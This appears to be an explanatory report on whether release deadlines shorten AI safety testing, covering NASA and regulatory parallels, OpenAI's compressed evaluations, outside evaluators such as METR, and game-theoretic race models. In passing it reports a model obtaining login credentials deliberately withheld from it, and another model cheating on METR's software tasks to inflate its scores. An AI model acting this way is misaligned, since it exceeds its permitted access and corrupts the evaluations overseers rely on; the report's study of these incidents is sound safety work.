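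The patent study gives the strongest causal evidence, but it concerns hours of work, not a fixed date. An examiner can spend longer on a difficult application and make up the time on an easier one, but a launch team can't take time from another launch. A fixed date might therefore do more harm than the patent results suggest. But reviewers may resist pressure better when lives are at stake. The drug study is closer to a safety deadline because it involves both a fixed date and risk to lives, but its comparison is weaker.

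### Protections and their results

Making sure senior managers heard about safety problems was an obvious remedy after Challenger, but it would not have been enough to save Columbia. The four most senior officials the Challenger commission asked had not known of Thiokol's objections, and the launch director said he would not have launched if he had known about the temperature limit. The commission also found that no system made all levels of management consider waivers of launch restrictions. In Columbia's case, senior shuttle managers attended the review that discussed the foam loss of October 2002, and they approved the launch even though NASA's top safety official questioned the case for flying.

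NASA also had safety staff who were meant to act as a check, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that those working on the shuttle programme had stayed silent about the foam. The board recommended an independent technical authority that would control technical requirements and decide on every waiver. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs. A shuttle manager who wanted to relax a rule to meet a date would then need permission from someone who gained nothing by meeting it. NASA could still set deadlines, but the board asked it to keep checking whether the risks it took to meet them were acceptable.

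NASA created such an authority, but its head could still be overruled. In June 2006, the chief engineer and the head of safety both opposed the next shuttle launch because of an unresolved foam problem. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, decided to launch anyway, partly because a delay would have put more pressure on later flights before the shuttle's planned retirement in 2010. The shuttle returned safely, though one success is weak evidence that he judged the risk correctly. Under the new system, the objections at least reached the person who made the decision, which had not happened in 1986.

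A regulator can also make its deadline less rigid. The FDA's 90% target lets one review in ten run late, and KFF Health News notes that no law requires the agency to meet its target dates. In principle, reviewers can take longer on the most difficult drugs. The bunching of approvals suggests that they still treated the date as important, perhaps because each late decision counted against the 10% allowance.

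The most direct protection is more time. In 2010 the US Patent Office gave examiners two more hours per application, about a tenth of the average allowance. All examiners received the extra time at once, so comparing promoted examiners with others can't show whether it improved their decisions. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that giving everyone the hours of a grade 7 examiner would lower the grant rate by about 14 percentage points and result in 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year. Doubling everyone's time would lower the rate by 19 points, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* (2019).

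Longer reviews cost more money, and they can lengthen the queue if the number of reviewers stays the same. In a proposal for The Hamilton Project (2023), Frakes and Wasserman therefore recommended giving patent examiners more time, especially senior examiners, while limiting repeat applications to reduce the backlog. They also proposed raising examination fees and ending the fees the Patent Office collects when it issues a patent, so that it would no longer earn more by approving more applications.

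## Have release schedules cut safety testing at AI companies?

OpenAI gave testers six months to examine GPT-4 in 2023 but only days for some of its models two years later, according to people involved in the work. There is good evidence for the drop, but it is much harder to tell whether the shorter tests were worse, because OpenAI had also automated many of them and nobody has measured whether the hurry caused any harm. Most of the published evidence concerns OpenAI, so it shows little about other companies.

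### From a finished model to a release

Before releasing a model, a careful developer measures what dangerous things it can do, has people try to misuse it, lets outsiders test it, fixes the problems they find and checks that the fixes work. Someone then has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, every new frontier model first takes automated tests of its abilities in biology and chemistry, in hacking and in AI research. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. If the group wants more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", which may include experts trying to misuse the model, laboratory studies and tests by outside evaluators. If the automated scores are low enough, the group can recommend no further action, so the policy allows OpenAI to release a model based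 on automated tests alone.

The group only advises. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. The same person may therefore both accept the remaining risk and want the launch to happen on time. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted NASA to end a similar arrangement. However, a safety committee of OpenAI's board, which sits above the chief executive, can delay a major release while safety concerns remain, according to OpenAI's (2025) update for the Paris AI summit.

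More staff or more computing power can speed up some of the steps before a release, but others have a minimum length.

| Step | What limits its speed |
|---|---|
| Automated capability tests | Computing power, and repairs when the tests break |
| Attempts at misuse by experts | The number of skilled testers |
| Laboratory studies | The length of the experiments |
| Outside evaluation | Setting up access, learning how the model behaves, and checking results by hand |
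| Fixes and retesting | Each change to the model can make earlier results out of date |
| Trial use inside the company | Some problems appear only in long, realistic work |

METR typically needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon. The roughly 1,000 test runs could in theory finish in about a day. Preparation, restarts and checking for cheating take up the rest of the time, so faster computers would not save much time. If METR found a serious flaw at the end of a two-week window, the developer would have no time to fix the model and test it again.

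Trial use is the hardest step to shorten. In February 2026, Anthropic reviewed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting its staff use the model widely, the first time it had arranged such a review. Anthropic's system card, the safety document that accompanies a model, reports a few dozen significant incidents during the internal use that followed. In several, the model obtained login credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld from it. The company's automated tests had not shown how serious this behaviour could be, because they were poor at imitating long sessions on networked computers. Running them for another month would probably not have helped. Anthropic adjusted the model's training several times in response, and it saw nothing as severe from the final version.

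### OpenAI's testing times from 2023 to 2025

| Model | Year | Reported time for safety testing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | Six months |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | One week |
| o3 | 2025 | Days |

The figure for GPT-4o comes from a Washington Post report, which The Decoder summarizes in *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. Three people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI's leaders had set a launch date in May 2024, and that safety staff felt pressure to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks to meet it. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." The company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

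An OpenAI spokeswoman denied that the company had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the testing team said that the team had completed all the tests, but on a compressed timeline, and that OpenAI was rethinking its approach. This is the best evidence that a release date shortened testing at an AI company, because someone speaking for the testing team confirmed that the timeline was compressed.

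In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate new models. It cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). One person then testing the reasoning model o3 called the approach "reckless", City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports. The sources blamed competition from Meta, Google and xAI.

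They also had two complaints about OpenAI's testing, which The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* describes. OpenAI had committed to further training special versions of its models on relevant material to see how much they could help someone build a biological weapon. This takes custom data and outside experts, and OpenAI had reportedly done it only with older, weaker models. The safety report for o3-mini, a newer model, gave such a result for GPT-4o but none for the newer models.

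The other complaint was that OpenAI ran some tests on checkpoints, which are versions of a model still in development. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Testing checkpoints can matter because later training can change how a model behaves, as it did with the riskiest behaviour of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The final version of that model was safer than the one staff had first used, but further training can also add abilities that earlier tests could not have found.

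Almost all the critics were anonymous, and unhappy employees may be more willing to talk to reporters than satisfied ones. But two newspapers reported the same pattern a year apart, and OpenAI defended the quality of its testing without giving a different figure for how long it took. The size of the drop is less certain, because the week for GPT-4o seems to refer to one set of tests for catastrophic risks, while the six months for GPT-4 may cover a wider range of safety work.

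### OpenAI's case for faster testing

OpenAI responded that its methods had become more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated tests to keep up.

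If companies release models more often, testing time per model is a misleading measure. Suppose a company goes from releasing one model a year after 26 weeks of testing to releasing ten a year after two weeks each. The time per model has fallen by 92%, but the company still does 20 weeks of testing a year. If each model differs only slightly from the last, most of what testers learned about the previous one may still apply. The argument is weaker for a model that can do something new, as reasoning models could.

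Automation also speeds up the easiest part of testing. In June, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. The model's 50% time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted it as success. An automated scorer that missed the cheating would have exaggerated the horizon more than twentyfold. METR considered neither number reliable, so it used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

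Automated tests can also become too easy for the most capable models. Mythos Preview did so well on many of Anthropic's objectively scored tests that the company had to rely more on performance trends and its staff's impressions. Both take time to collect and are open to interpretation, so a deadline can more easily influence the conclusion.

Applying the old and new methods to the same model and counting the problems each missed would test OpenAI's claim directly. The company's reported reply did not include such a comparison. Faster testing may well have been just as good for some risks, but outsiders had to rely on the company's claim.

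### How much time outside evaluators get

Outside evaluators have described the limits of short access on the record. METR had about ten days with OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024. It found that the model did no better than the best public models it had already tested, but it could not confidently put an upper limit on what the model could do. The failures it saw might have come from the model or from a poor setup, and finding out which takes time.

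METR reported in April 2025 that it had evaluated o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, "in a relatively short time" and with only simple supporting software, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected more effort to produce higher scores. TechCrunch at first compared the testing time unfavourably with o1's. *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*, a repost of the article, includes TechCrunch's later clarification that METR had not meant to suggest it had less time than before. So METR's statement is evidence that testing time was short, but not that OpenAI had shortened it.

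A hurried capability test usually makes a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is. A model can fail a task it is able to do if the evaluator hasn't yet found the right tools or instructions, so less preparation tends to produce lower scores. OpenAI's framework treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do.

More testing time does not always produce a better evaluation. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview during a limited window in March 2026. METR estimated a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a range of 8.5 to 55 hours. Another month with the model would probably not have made the estimate much more precise, because only five of METR's tasks take a person 16 hours or longer. METR published the estimate on 8 May, after Anthropic had given the model to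 selected partners in April, though Anthropic may have seen the result sooner.

Evaluators also need access to more than the model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final version, another version without safeguards, and the model's unedited reasoning, which addresses part of the 2025 complaint about checkpoints. OpenAI also told METR about incidents during internal use. But METR explained that no traditional test before release could establish whether a model had merely learned to avoid detection, because that would require deep access to a company's internal systems. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on private information. METR says it changed none of its conclusions after OpenAI's review, but it warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

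Outside evaluators gained more access to AI companies in late 2026. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. In November, OpenAI made agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research, which was to have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

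Apollo's four-month assessment is far longer than outsiders had spent at OpenAI a few months before. Three researchers who investigated a July security breach at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, got two days at OpenAI and eventually six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to read that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Under the new agreement, OpenAI can still withhold information from Apollo and choose which staff it talks to. The assessment also doesn't have to finish before any particular release, so it may improve OpenAI's general practices without giving anyone more time to examine the next model.

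### Whether shorter tests have caused harm

No study has linked shorter testing of AI models to more harm. A simple comparison would be hard to interpret because the most worrying models may also take the longest to test, as with drug approvals. There have also been few major releases, and a company may never learn that someone used its model to plan an attack.

The public record would look the same whether or not hurried testers had underestimated o3 and o4-mini. According to OpenAI's system card, the Safety Advisory Group judged both models to be below the "High" danger level in all three fields. If that judgment was right, a longer test would only have confirmed it. If the testers had underestimated the models, OpenAI would have released them without the safeguards that the "High" level requires.

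Safety testing has sometimes delayed releases. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on time in May 2024 but held back its new voice feature until the autumn for more safety testing. By November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety requirements that slowed the company's releases.

Outside testing can also fall behind without anyone cutting it. In May 2026, METR had not published time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or xAI's Grok 4.3. It said its capacity is limited and it may skip some releases entirely. If companies release models faster than evaluators can hire and train people, a smaller share of models will get an independent check, even if each evaluation takes as long as before.

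### The rival-release clause

The *Preparedness Framework* appeared four days after the Financial Times report. It contains a clause for the case where another developer releases a system with dangerous abilities and without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that field, on four conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed what the rival did.
- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
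- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

The clause concerns safeguards, not tests, but it could still affect the schedule. Safeguards take time to build and check, so a company that needs fewer of them can release sooner.

OpenAI reasons that a rival's release raises the risk to everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own precautions can achieve. If people can already get dangerous help from a model without safeguards, refusing to provide the same help prevents less harm. Strict safeguards also have drawbacks, such as blocking legitimate researchers. And a company that states its conditions for relaxing a rule in advance is easier to hold to account than one that abandons the rule under pressure.

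The clause was one of the main targets of criticism when the framework came out, according to Fortune (2025). One weakness is that a small change in the total risk can hide a large change in OpenAI's contribution. Suppose a rival's model creates a 5% chance of a catastrophe, and OpenAI's model would add 0.1 percentage points with full safeguards or 0.5 with weaker ones. Relaxing the safeguards raises the total only from 5.1% to 5.5%, which may not look meaningful, but OpenAI's contribution becomes five times as large. The framework does not specify how large an increase is too large, and OpenAI makes that judgement itself.

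The fourth condition stops OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer. But it also ties OpenAI's minimum standard to the rival with the weakest safeguards, and that rival may have been reckless or in a hurry.

Outsiders might also find it hard to tell how far OpenAI had lowered its standards. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the normal requirements are already very vague, because the framework does not make clear how much assurance is enough.

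It is unclear whether the 2025 clause still applies to OpenAI's strongest models. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new legal requirements, and it has no such clause. OpenAI (2026) said then that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. But in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company called its original framework, written mostly in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own.

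## Does a race reward a developer for testing less?

A race rewards a developer for testing less when the benefit of being first outweighs the extra risk to that developer. Whether it does depends on how likely a rushed model is to fail, who bears the losses if it fails, and what the developer expects its rival to do. Economists and philosophers have modelled this choice, mostly with invented numbers, so their models are more useful for identifying what would make testing worthwhile for a developer than for predicting what any company will do.

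### An example with two developers

Suppose two developers are about to release similar AI models, and each can either test fully or rush. Being first is worth 100 to a developer, being second is worth 20, and a tie is worth 60. Developers that make the same choice tie. A failure costs the developer responsible 100, and full testing leaves a 5% chance of one. If p is the chance of failure, a developer's expected payoff is:

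payoff = (1 − p) × value of position − 100p

If both test, each gets 0.95 × 60 − 5, or 52. The other payoffs depend on how often a rushed model fails.

| Chance that a rushed model fails | Test while rival tests | Rush while rival tests | Test while rival rushes | Rush while rival rushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52 | 60 | 14 | 28 |
| 25% | 52 | 50 | 14 | 20 |
| 30% | 52 | 40 | 14 | 12 |

At 20%, a developer gets a higher payoff by rushing, whatever its rival does. Both developers rush and get 28 each, although they would get 52 each if both tested. Promising each other to test would not be enough, because either could raise its payoff from 52 to 60 by breaking the promise.

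At 25%, each developer does best by copying the other, so good evidence that a rival is testing could be enough to make both test. At 30%, testing is the better choice even if the rival rushes.

The exact boundaries are 24% and 28.75%, so a small change in the estimated risk can change the decision. Real developers don't know the risk and may disagree about it. If one estimates it at 20% and the other at 25%, the more optimistic developer will rush, and the other will rush too if it expects this.

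The example counts only the harm to the developer whose model fails. Suppose each failure also reduced the rival's payoff by 100. At 20%, the race would then be worth only 8 to each developer if both rushed and 47 if both tested. Each would still do better by rushing, because it can't change its rival's chance of failure. Harm to the public likewise makes the race worse without giving either developer more reason to test.

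*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds a similar pattern when two firms can change speed at any time and a disaster would end both firms' profits. If the risk of disaster is low, the firms race. If it is intermediate, they may race or hold back, and if it is high, only holding back is stable. Faster progress in safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, because a firm that pauses can safely continue sooner.

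### Why more rivals and more information can raise the risk

The best-known model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each of n teams has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity between the teams.

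Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each then has a 1/n chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount, ε, raises that chance by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster, but this matters only in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when s = μ/(en), so:

risk of disaster = 1 − μ/(en)

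The risk is zero if the formula gives a negative number. Adding teams raises the risk because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own shortcuts.

The table uses the model's highest enmity level (e = 1), at which a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. It sets μ to 2, so capability can vary twice as much as safety.

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
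|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information raises the risk because teams can see when they need to cut corners. A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking fewer precautions, and a strong team that sees a rival close behind has to do the same. If the leader is 0.3 ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.5, the second team can win with a safety level just below 0.2, which it prefers to losing. To prevent this, the leader has to lower its own safety level to 0.3, where its rival could win only by making disaster certain. With a lead of 1 or more, the leader could be completely safe.

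Adding teams can make the race less dangerous if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than precautions. In that case, only weak teams skimp on precautions, and a weak team rarely wins against many others.

Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite conclusion, that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that hides new capabilities can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose a safety level once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can react to each other. AI companies release models repeatedly, so the second model is closer to their situation. But learning that a rival is just behind could still tempt a company to hurry.

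Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the race has one winner, that only the winner's precautions matter, and that every precaution slows development. Their model has no customers, courts or regulators. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that an AI race may have no finish line. If so, a company that falls behind can recover with its next model, although a company near the front still has reason to hurry.

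The finding about the number of rivals depends less on these assumptions. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that dividing an industry's resources among more firms shifts them from safety to speed. Gan (2026) sets up a model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* in which three racing labs run a 75% risk of catastrophe. With the other inputs unchanged, the risk is 53% with two labs and 81% with four.

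Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that in a large enough market, firms race to achieve AGI even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them. Askell and colleagues explain that a company could knowingly build something it considers worse than nothing if it expects a rival to release something even worse.

### When care pays

Companies in most industries have commercial reasons to make safe products. Askell and colleagues, who were all at OpenAI, write that customers pay less for products they know to be unsafe, accidents damage a company's reputation, and courts and regulators can impose costs. Drug companies gain by reaching the market early, but they don't compete by abandoning safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that these pressures make the companies bear much of the cost of unsafe drugs.

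Greater liability could remove the incentive to rush in the two-developer example. If a failure cost the developer 200 instead of 100, testing would be the better choice even when a rushed model fails only 20% of the time. If its rival tested, a developer would get 47 from testing and 40 from rushing. If its rival rushed, it would get 9 from testing and 8 from rushing.

These incentives are weaker for AI. Customers can't easily judge whether a model is safe, and the developer may not know either. Much of the harm could fall on people who never bought the product, and a catastrophe could cause more damage than the company could pay for. Regulators need detailed technical knowledge, and companies can move to countries with looser rules.

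Being first may also be worth less than companies think. A later company can copy the leader's research, see what customers want and learn how regulators will react. Askell and colleagues cite evidence that these advantages often outweigh those of being first. If that is true in AI, a developer that takes time to test loses less than it might expect.

Requiring more safety work may not slow the race. In Gan's model of competing labs, raising safety's share of computing power from 5% to 25% lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. But the labs also increase capability research from 50% of their computing power to 75%, which cancels part of the benefit.

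### What delay costs in a fast takeoff

The faster progress is, the more of it a developer gives up for each month of testing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines double the rate of progress as two years' normal progress in one. At that pace, a developer that tests for three months gives up six months of progress at the former rate. At the tenfold pace that Chan and colleagues think possible after full automation, it would give up two and a half years of progress at today's rate.

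Faster progress doesn't necessarily let a rival catch up sooner. If both developers work at the same pace, a rival three months behind catches up with a paused leader in three months, whether that pace is fast or slow. But a lead built before progress sped up shrinks. A six-month lead at the old pace lasts only three months against a rival that has doubled its pace. Once the leader falls behind, each month of delay leaves it further behind in capability.

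Fast takeoff could therefore make second place less valuable. In the two-developer example, suppose second place becomes worth nothing and the value of a tie falls to 50, while the losses from failure stay at 100. Both developers now rush when a rushed model has a 25% chance of failing. At 30%, where testing was previously the better choice whatever the rival did, a developer should now test only if it expects the other to test.

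Other effects weaken the incentive to test less. A rushed model may be more likely to fail if its developers have had less time to understand it, which makes testing more valuable. AI can also speed up some tests.

Markets and courts may be too slow to discourage a company from testing less, because it could gain a large advantage before customers discover a fault or a court awards damages. Askell and colleagues add that rapid progress could make the race more like a single contest than a series of them, which would give companies fewer chances to build trust or respond to a rival that broke an agreement.

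### Why slowing down can raise or lower risk

Delay does not automatically make AI safer. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, separates two sources of danger in a model of rival countries. State hazard comes from having an AI model of a given capability in use, and it adds risk every month. Step hazard comes from training a more capable model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it adds risk with each gain in capability. The total is:

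risk per month = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

Here h is the state hazard, k is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained, speed is how fast capability rises, and S is the stock of safety knowledge.

Slowing down spreads the same steps over a longer period, so it doesn't reduce their combined risk by itself. It also means spending more months at each level of capability, which increases the state hazard. Delay helps because researchers can learn more about safety before later steps, and that knowledge reduces both the risk from each step and the state hazard.

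Suppose one stage of development takes a month and carries a 1% state risk and a 2% step risk, for a total of about 3%. If the stage takes two months instead, the total rises to about 4% unless researchers learn something useful in that time. The delay lowers the total risk only if they cut both risks by more than a quarter. In Gan's main case, a year of safety research cuts later risks by about 64%. A complete pause also stops the step risk, though models already in use remain dangerous.

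Gan then adds a second country that starts six months behind the leader. This country initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, and it loses this source of progress as it catches up. A leader that pauses therefore stays ahead for 12 months instead of six.

| What the countries do | Risk of a global catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both race | 80% |
| The leader pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% |
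| Both pause for 12 months and do safety research | 27% |
| The leader slows whenever its monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% |

The ceiling makes the leader safer but the world less safe because of when it slows the leader. Most of the slowdown comes near the end, when AI is most capable, so the follower draws close and both countries have very dangerous systems for longer.

Gan's inputs are illustrative, and the results depend heavily on the assumption that the danger ends when one country reaches the last milestone. If the other country continues and remains dangerous, the leader's 12-month pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%. The numbers also don't apply directly to companies, whose leads may be much shorter than six months.

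### Should a careful developer try to stay ahead?

Some developers argue that a careful company has to keep up so that a careless one doesn't take the lead. Anthropic warns in its policy that if one developer paused to improve its protections while others continued, the world could become "less safe", because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates the precautions it plans to take whatever its competitors do from those it will commit to only if they do the same.

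The company adopted this approach in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports another reason for the change. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level could trigger expensive protections or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it.

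The race models support part of the case for staying ahead. In Armstrong's model, a leader that knows it has a large lead can take more precautions. Gan's risk ceiling shows how a leader's restraint can backfire. But a lead makes the world safer only if the leader is willing to give up some of it for testing. A developer with a six-month lead can do six months of extra testing, after which its rival will have caught up.

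Zvi Mowshowitz objects that hurrying also makes others hurry. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that a company can set a good example from second place or joint first. He cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them. Amodei reports that those companies then usually become much more interested in the practice. This could work even if Anthropic were not first, although a company far behind might attract fewer sought-after recruits.

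A developer may also be wrong about its rivals. If two companies each consider the other careless, both can use the argument to justify rushing. In the two-developer example with a 25% failure rate, that belief would make both rush when they could have tested. Askell and colleagues likewise warn that treating companies as driven only by profit can be self-fulfilling.

Restraint by one company can still reduce risk. In Gan's model of three labs, when one lab almost stops its capability research, its rivals partly slow down in response, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If all three labs followed the same limit, the risk would fall to 6%, so one lab acting alone achieves about 27% of the possible reduction. The rivals' response depends on the size of the prize for leading. With a smaller prize, they might speed up after a modest slowdown by one lab.

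The argument for staying ahead is also convenient for a company that wants to make money. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for slower progress, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. The argument could still be right, but its convenience is a reason to check whether a company has given up some of its lead for safety.

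Anthropic had tried to create a "race to the top", in which companies would compete on safety, but Amodei came to think that careful development at the frontier was not enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that companies also had to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up.

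## How do short timelines change which safety work is done?

People who expect advanced AI soon have reason to choose safety work that produces results within months. Testing the next model can help almost immediately, while founding a research field or training new researchers may take five years or more and come too late. But slow work can be worth so much more that even people with fairly short timelines should do some of it.

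### Quick and slow projects

Suppose a quick project produces 10 units of safety whenever advanced AI arrives. A slow project produces 40, but only if AI takes at least four years. If q is the chance of having four years:

expected value of the slow project = 40q

The slow project is better when q is above 25%.

Experts on the LEAP panel put the chance of AGI by 2039 at only about 20%, which makes the slow project worth more than 32 units to them. Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) gives about a one-in-five chance that AI will transform the world within five years, which makes the slow project worth at least 32 units to him. Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, if there were no slowdown and nothing close to a SAR had appeared by the end of 2028. If "surprised" means he gives that outcome a chance below 25%, he should choose the quick project.

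Ord also discusses a forecast by Kokotajlo, one of the best-known forecasters with short timelines, whose median date for AI as good as top experts was then 2030, four years away. On that forecast, the slow project was worth about 20 units, twice as much as the quick one. The quick project is worth more only if the chance of such AI within four years is above 75%. By November, Kokotajlo's group gave it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. A forecaster who gave 65% would probably pass 75% after including the next three years, but one who gave 35% might not.

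Probability isn't the only consideration. A commenter on the forum version of *Broad timelines* gave a 50% chance that AI research would take more than five years to automate fully, which favours the slow project, yet argued that most people should focus on short timelines. The commenter thought that an early arrival would be more dangerous, that fewer people were preparing for it, and that work aimed at it would usually still be useful if AI came later. Suppose each unit of safety is worth w times as much if AI arrives within four years. The slow project is then better only when:

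q > w / (w + 3)

The threshold is 25% if w is 1, 50% if w is 3 and 75% if w is 9. Two people who both see a 60% chance of having four years can therefore disagree about what to do if one sets w at 3 and the other at 9.

Ord agrees that safety work is probably more neglected now than it will be later, but he thinks people underrate slow projects. A book takes about five years to have an impact, so on his timeline it keeps about 80% of its expected value. Projects that recruit people can also grow for years. He guesses that if the option that seems best before considering AI timelines takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time after considering them.

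Some slow work, such as training researchers, is less vulnerable to changes in technology. Techniques designed for today's models may not suit those of 2035, but researchers can switch to new problems. Other work has to start early because each step depends on the one before, so hiring more people at the end would not make up the lost years.

### Why a mixture is usually best

The first team to work on a problem usually finds the easiest improvements. Suppose each extra team on the same kind of project adds half as much as the one before. Successive teams then add 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25 units on quick projects, and 40, 20, 10 and 5 on slow ones if there is enough time. The table shows how to divide four teams.

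| Chance of at least four years | Best split | Expected units | All four on the better kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 quick, 1 slow | 19.5 | 18.75 |
| 20% | 2 quick, 2 slow | 27 | 18.75 |
| 80% | 1 quick, 3 slow | 66 | 60 |

At 20%, a single team should choose a quick project, but four teams do best by splitting evenly between quick and longer projects. A researcher therefore needs to know what others are working on as well as when AI might arrive.

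There is little information about how safety researchers as a whole are responding to short timelines. Ord suspects that people already working on AI risk focus too much on the possibility that advanced AI arrives early, while governments and the rest of society prepare for it too little. He is unsure because it is hard to know everything the field is working on. Another commenter disagreed, having seen almost no research on how to solve problems other than alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) on a short timeline. Both views are impressions rather than counts of staff or projects, so they can't establish how far researchers have changed their work.

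### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would try to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. The company thought superintelligence could arrive that decade and promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team.

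OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, after ten months. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who said that the team never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for extra chips. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an anonymous summary and a weak source, puts the actual share at 1% to 2%.

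The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% to 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. A very small share in the first year could therefore have fit the last of these readings, but the team didn't last long enough to receive the rest.

Leike resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Five of Kahn's sources said the chip shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. Altman soon returned, Sutskever stopped working at the company, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share of chips. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start.

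Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded that safety work had to match the stakes of each new model. Kahn says their approach emphasizes testing models in development much more than theorizing about how to make future ones safe. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had moved the team's researchers into its wider research arm. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* quotes a more personal reason Altman later gave for the departure of so many safety researchers, which was that his "vibes don't really fit" with much traditional AI safety work.

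OpenAI moved towards quicker work, but commercial pressure and the fight over Altman's job could explain the change even if short timelines played no part.

The episode does show that slow projects also risk losing support before they finish. OpenAI reviewed its computing budget every quarter, so a four-year project would face about 16 reviews. If it had a 97% chance of surviving each one, it would have a 61% chance of surviving them all. In the earlier example, that would raise the threshold for choosing the slow project from 25% to about 41%.

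### A plan for AGI by 2027

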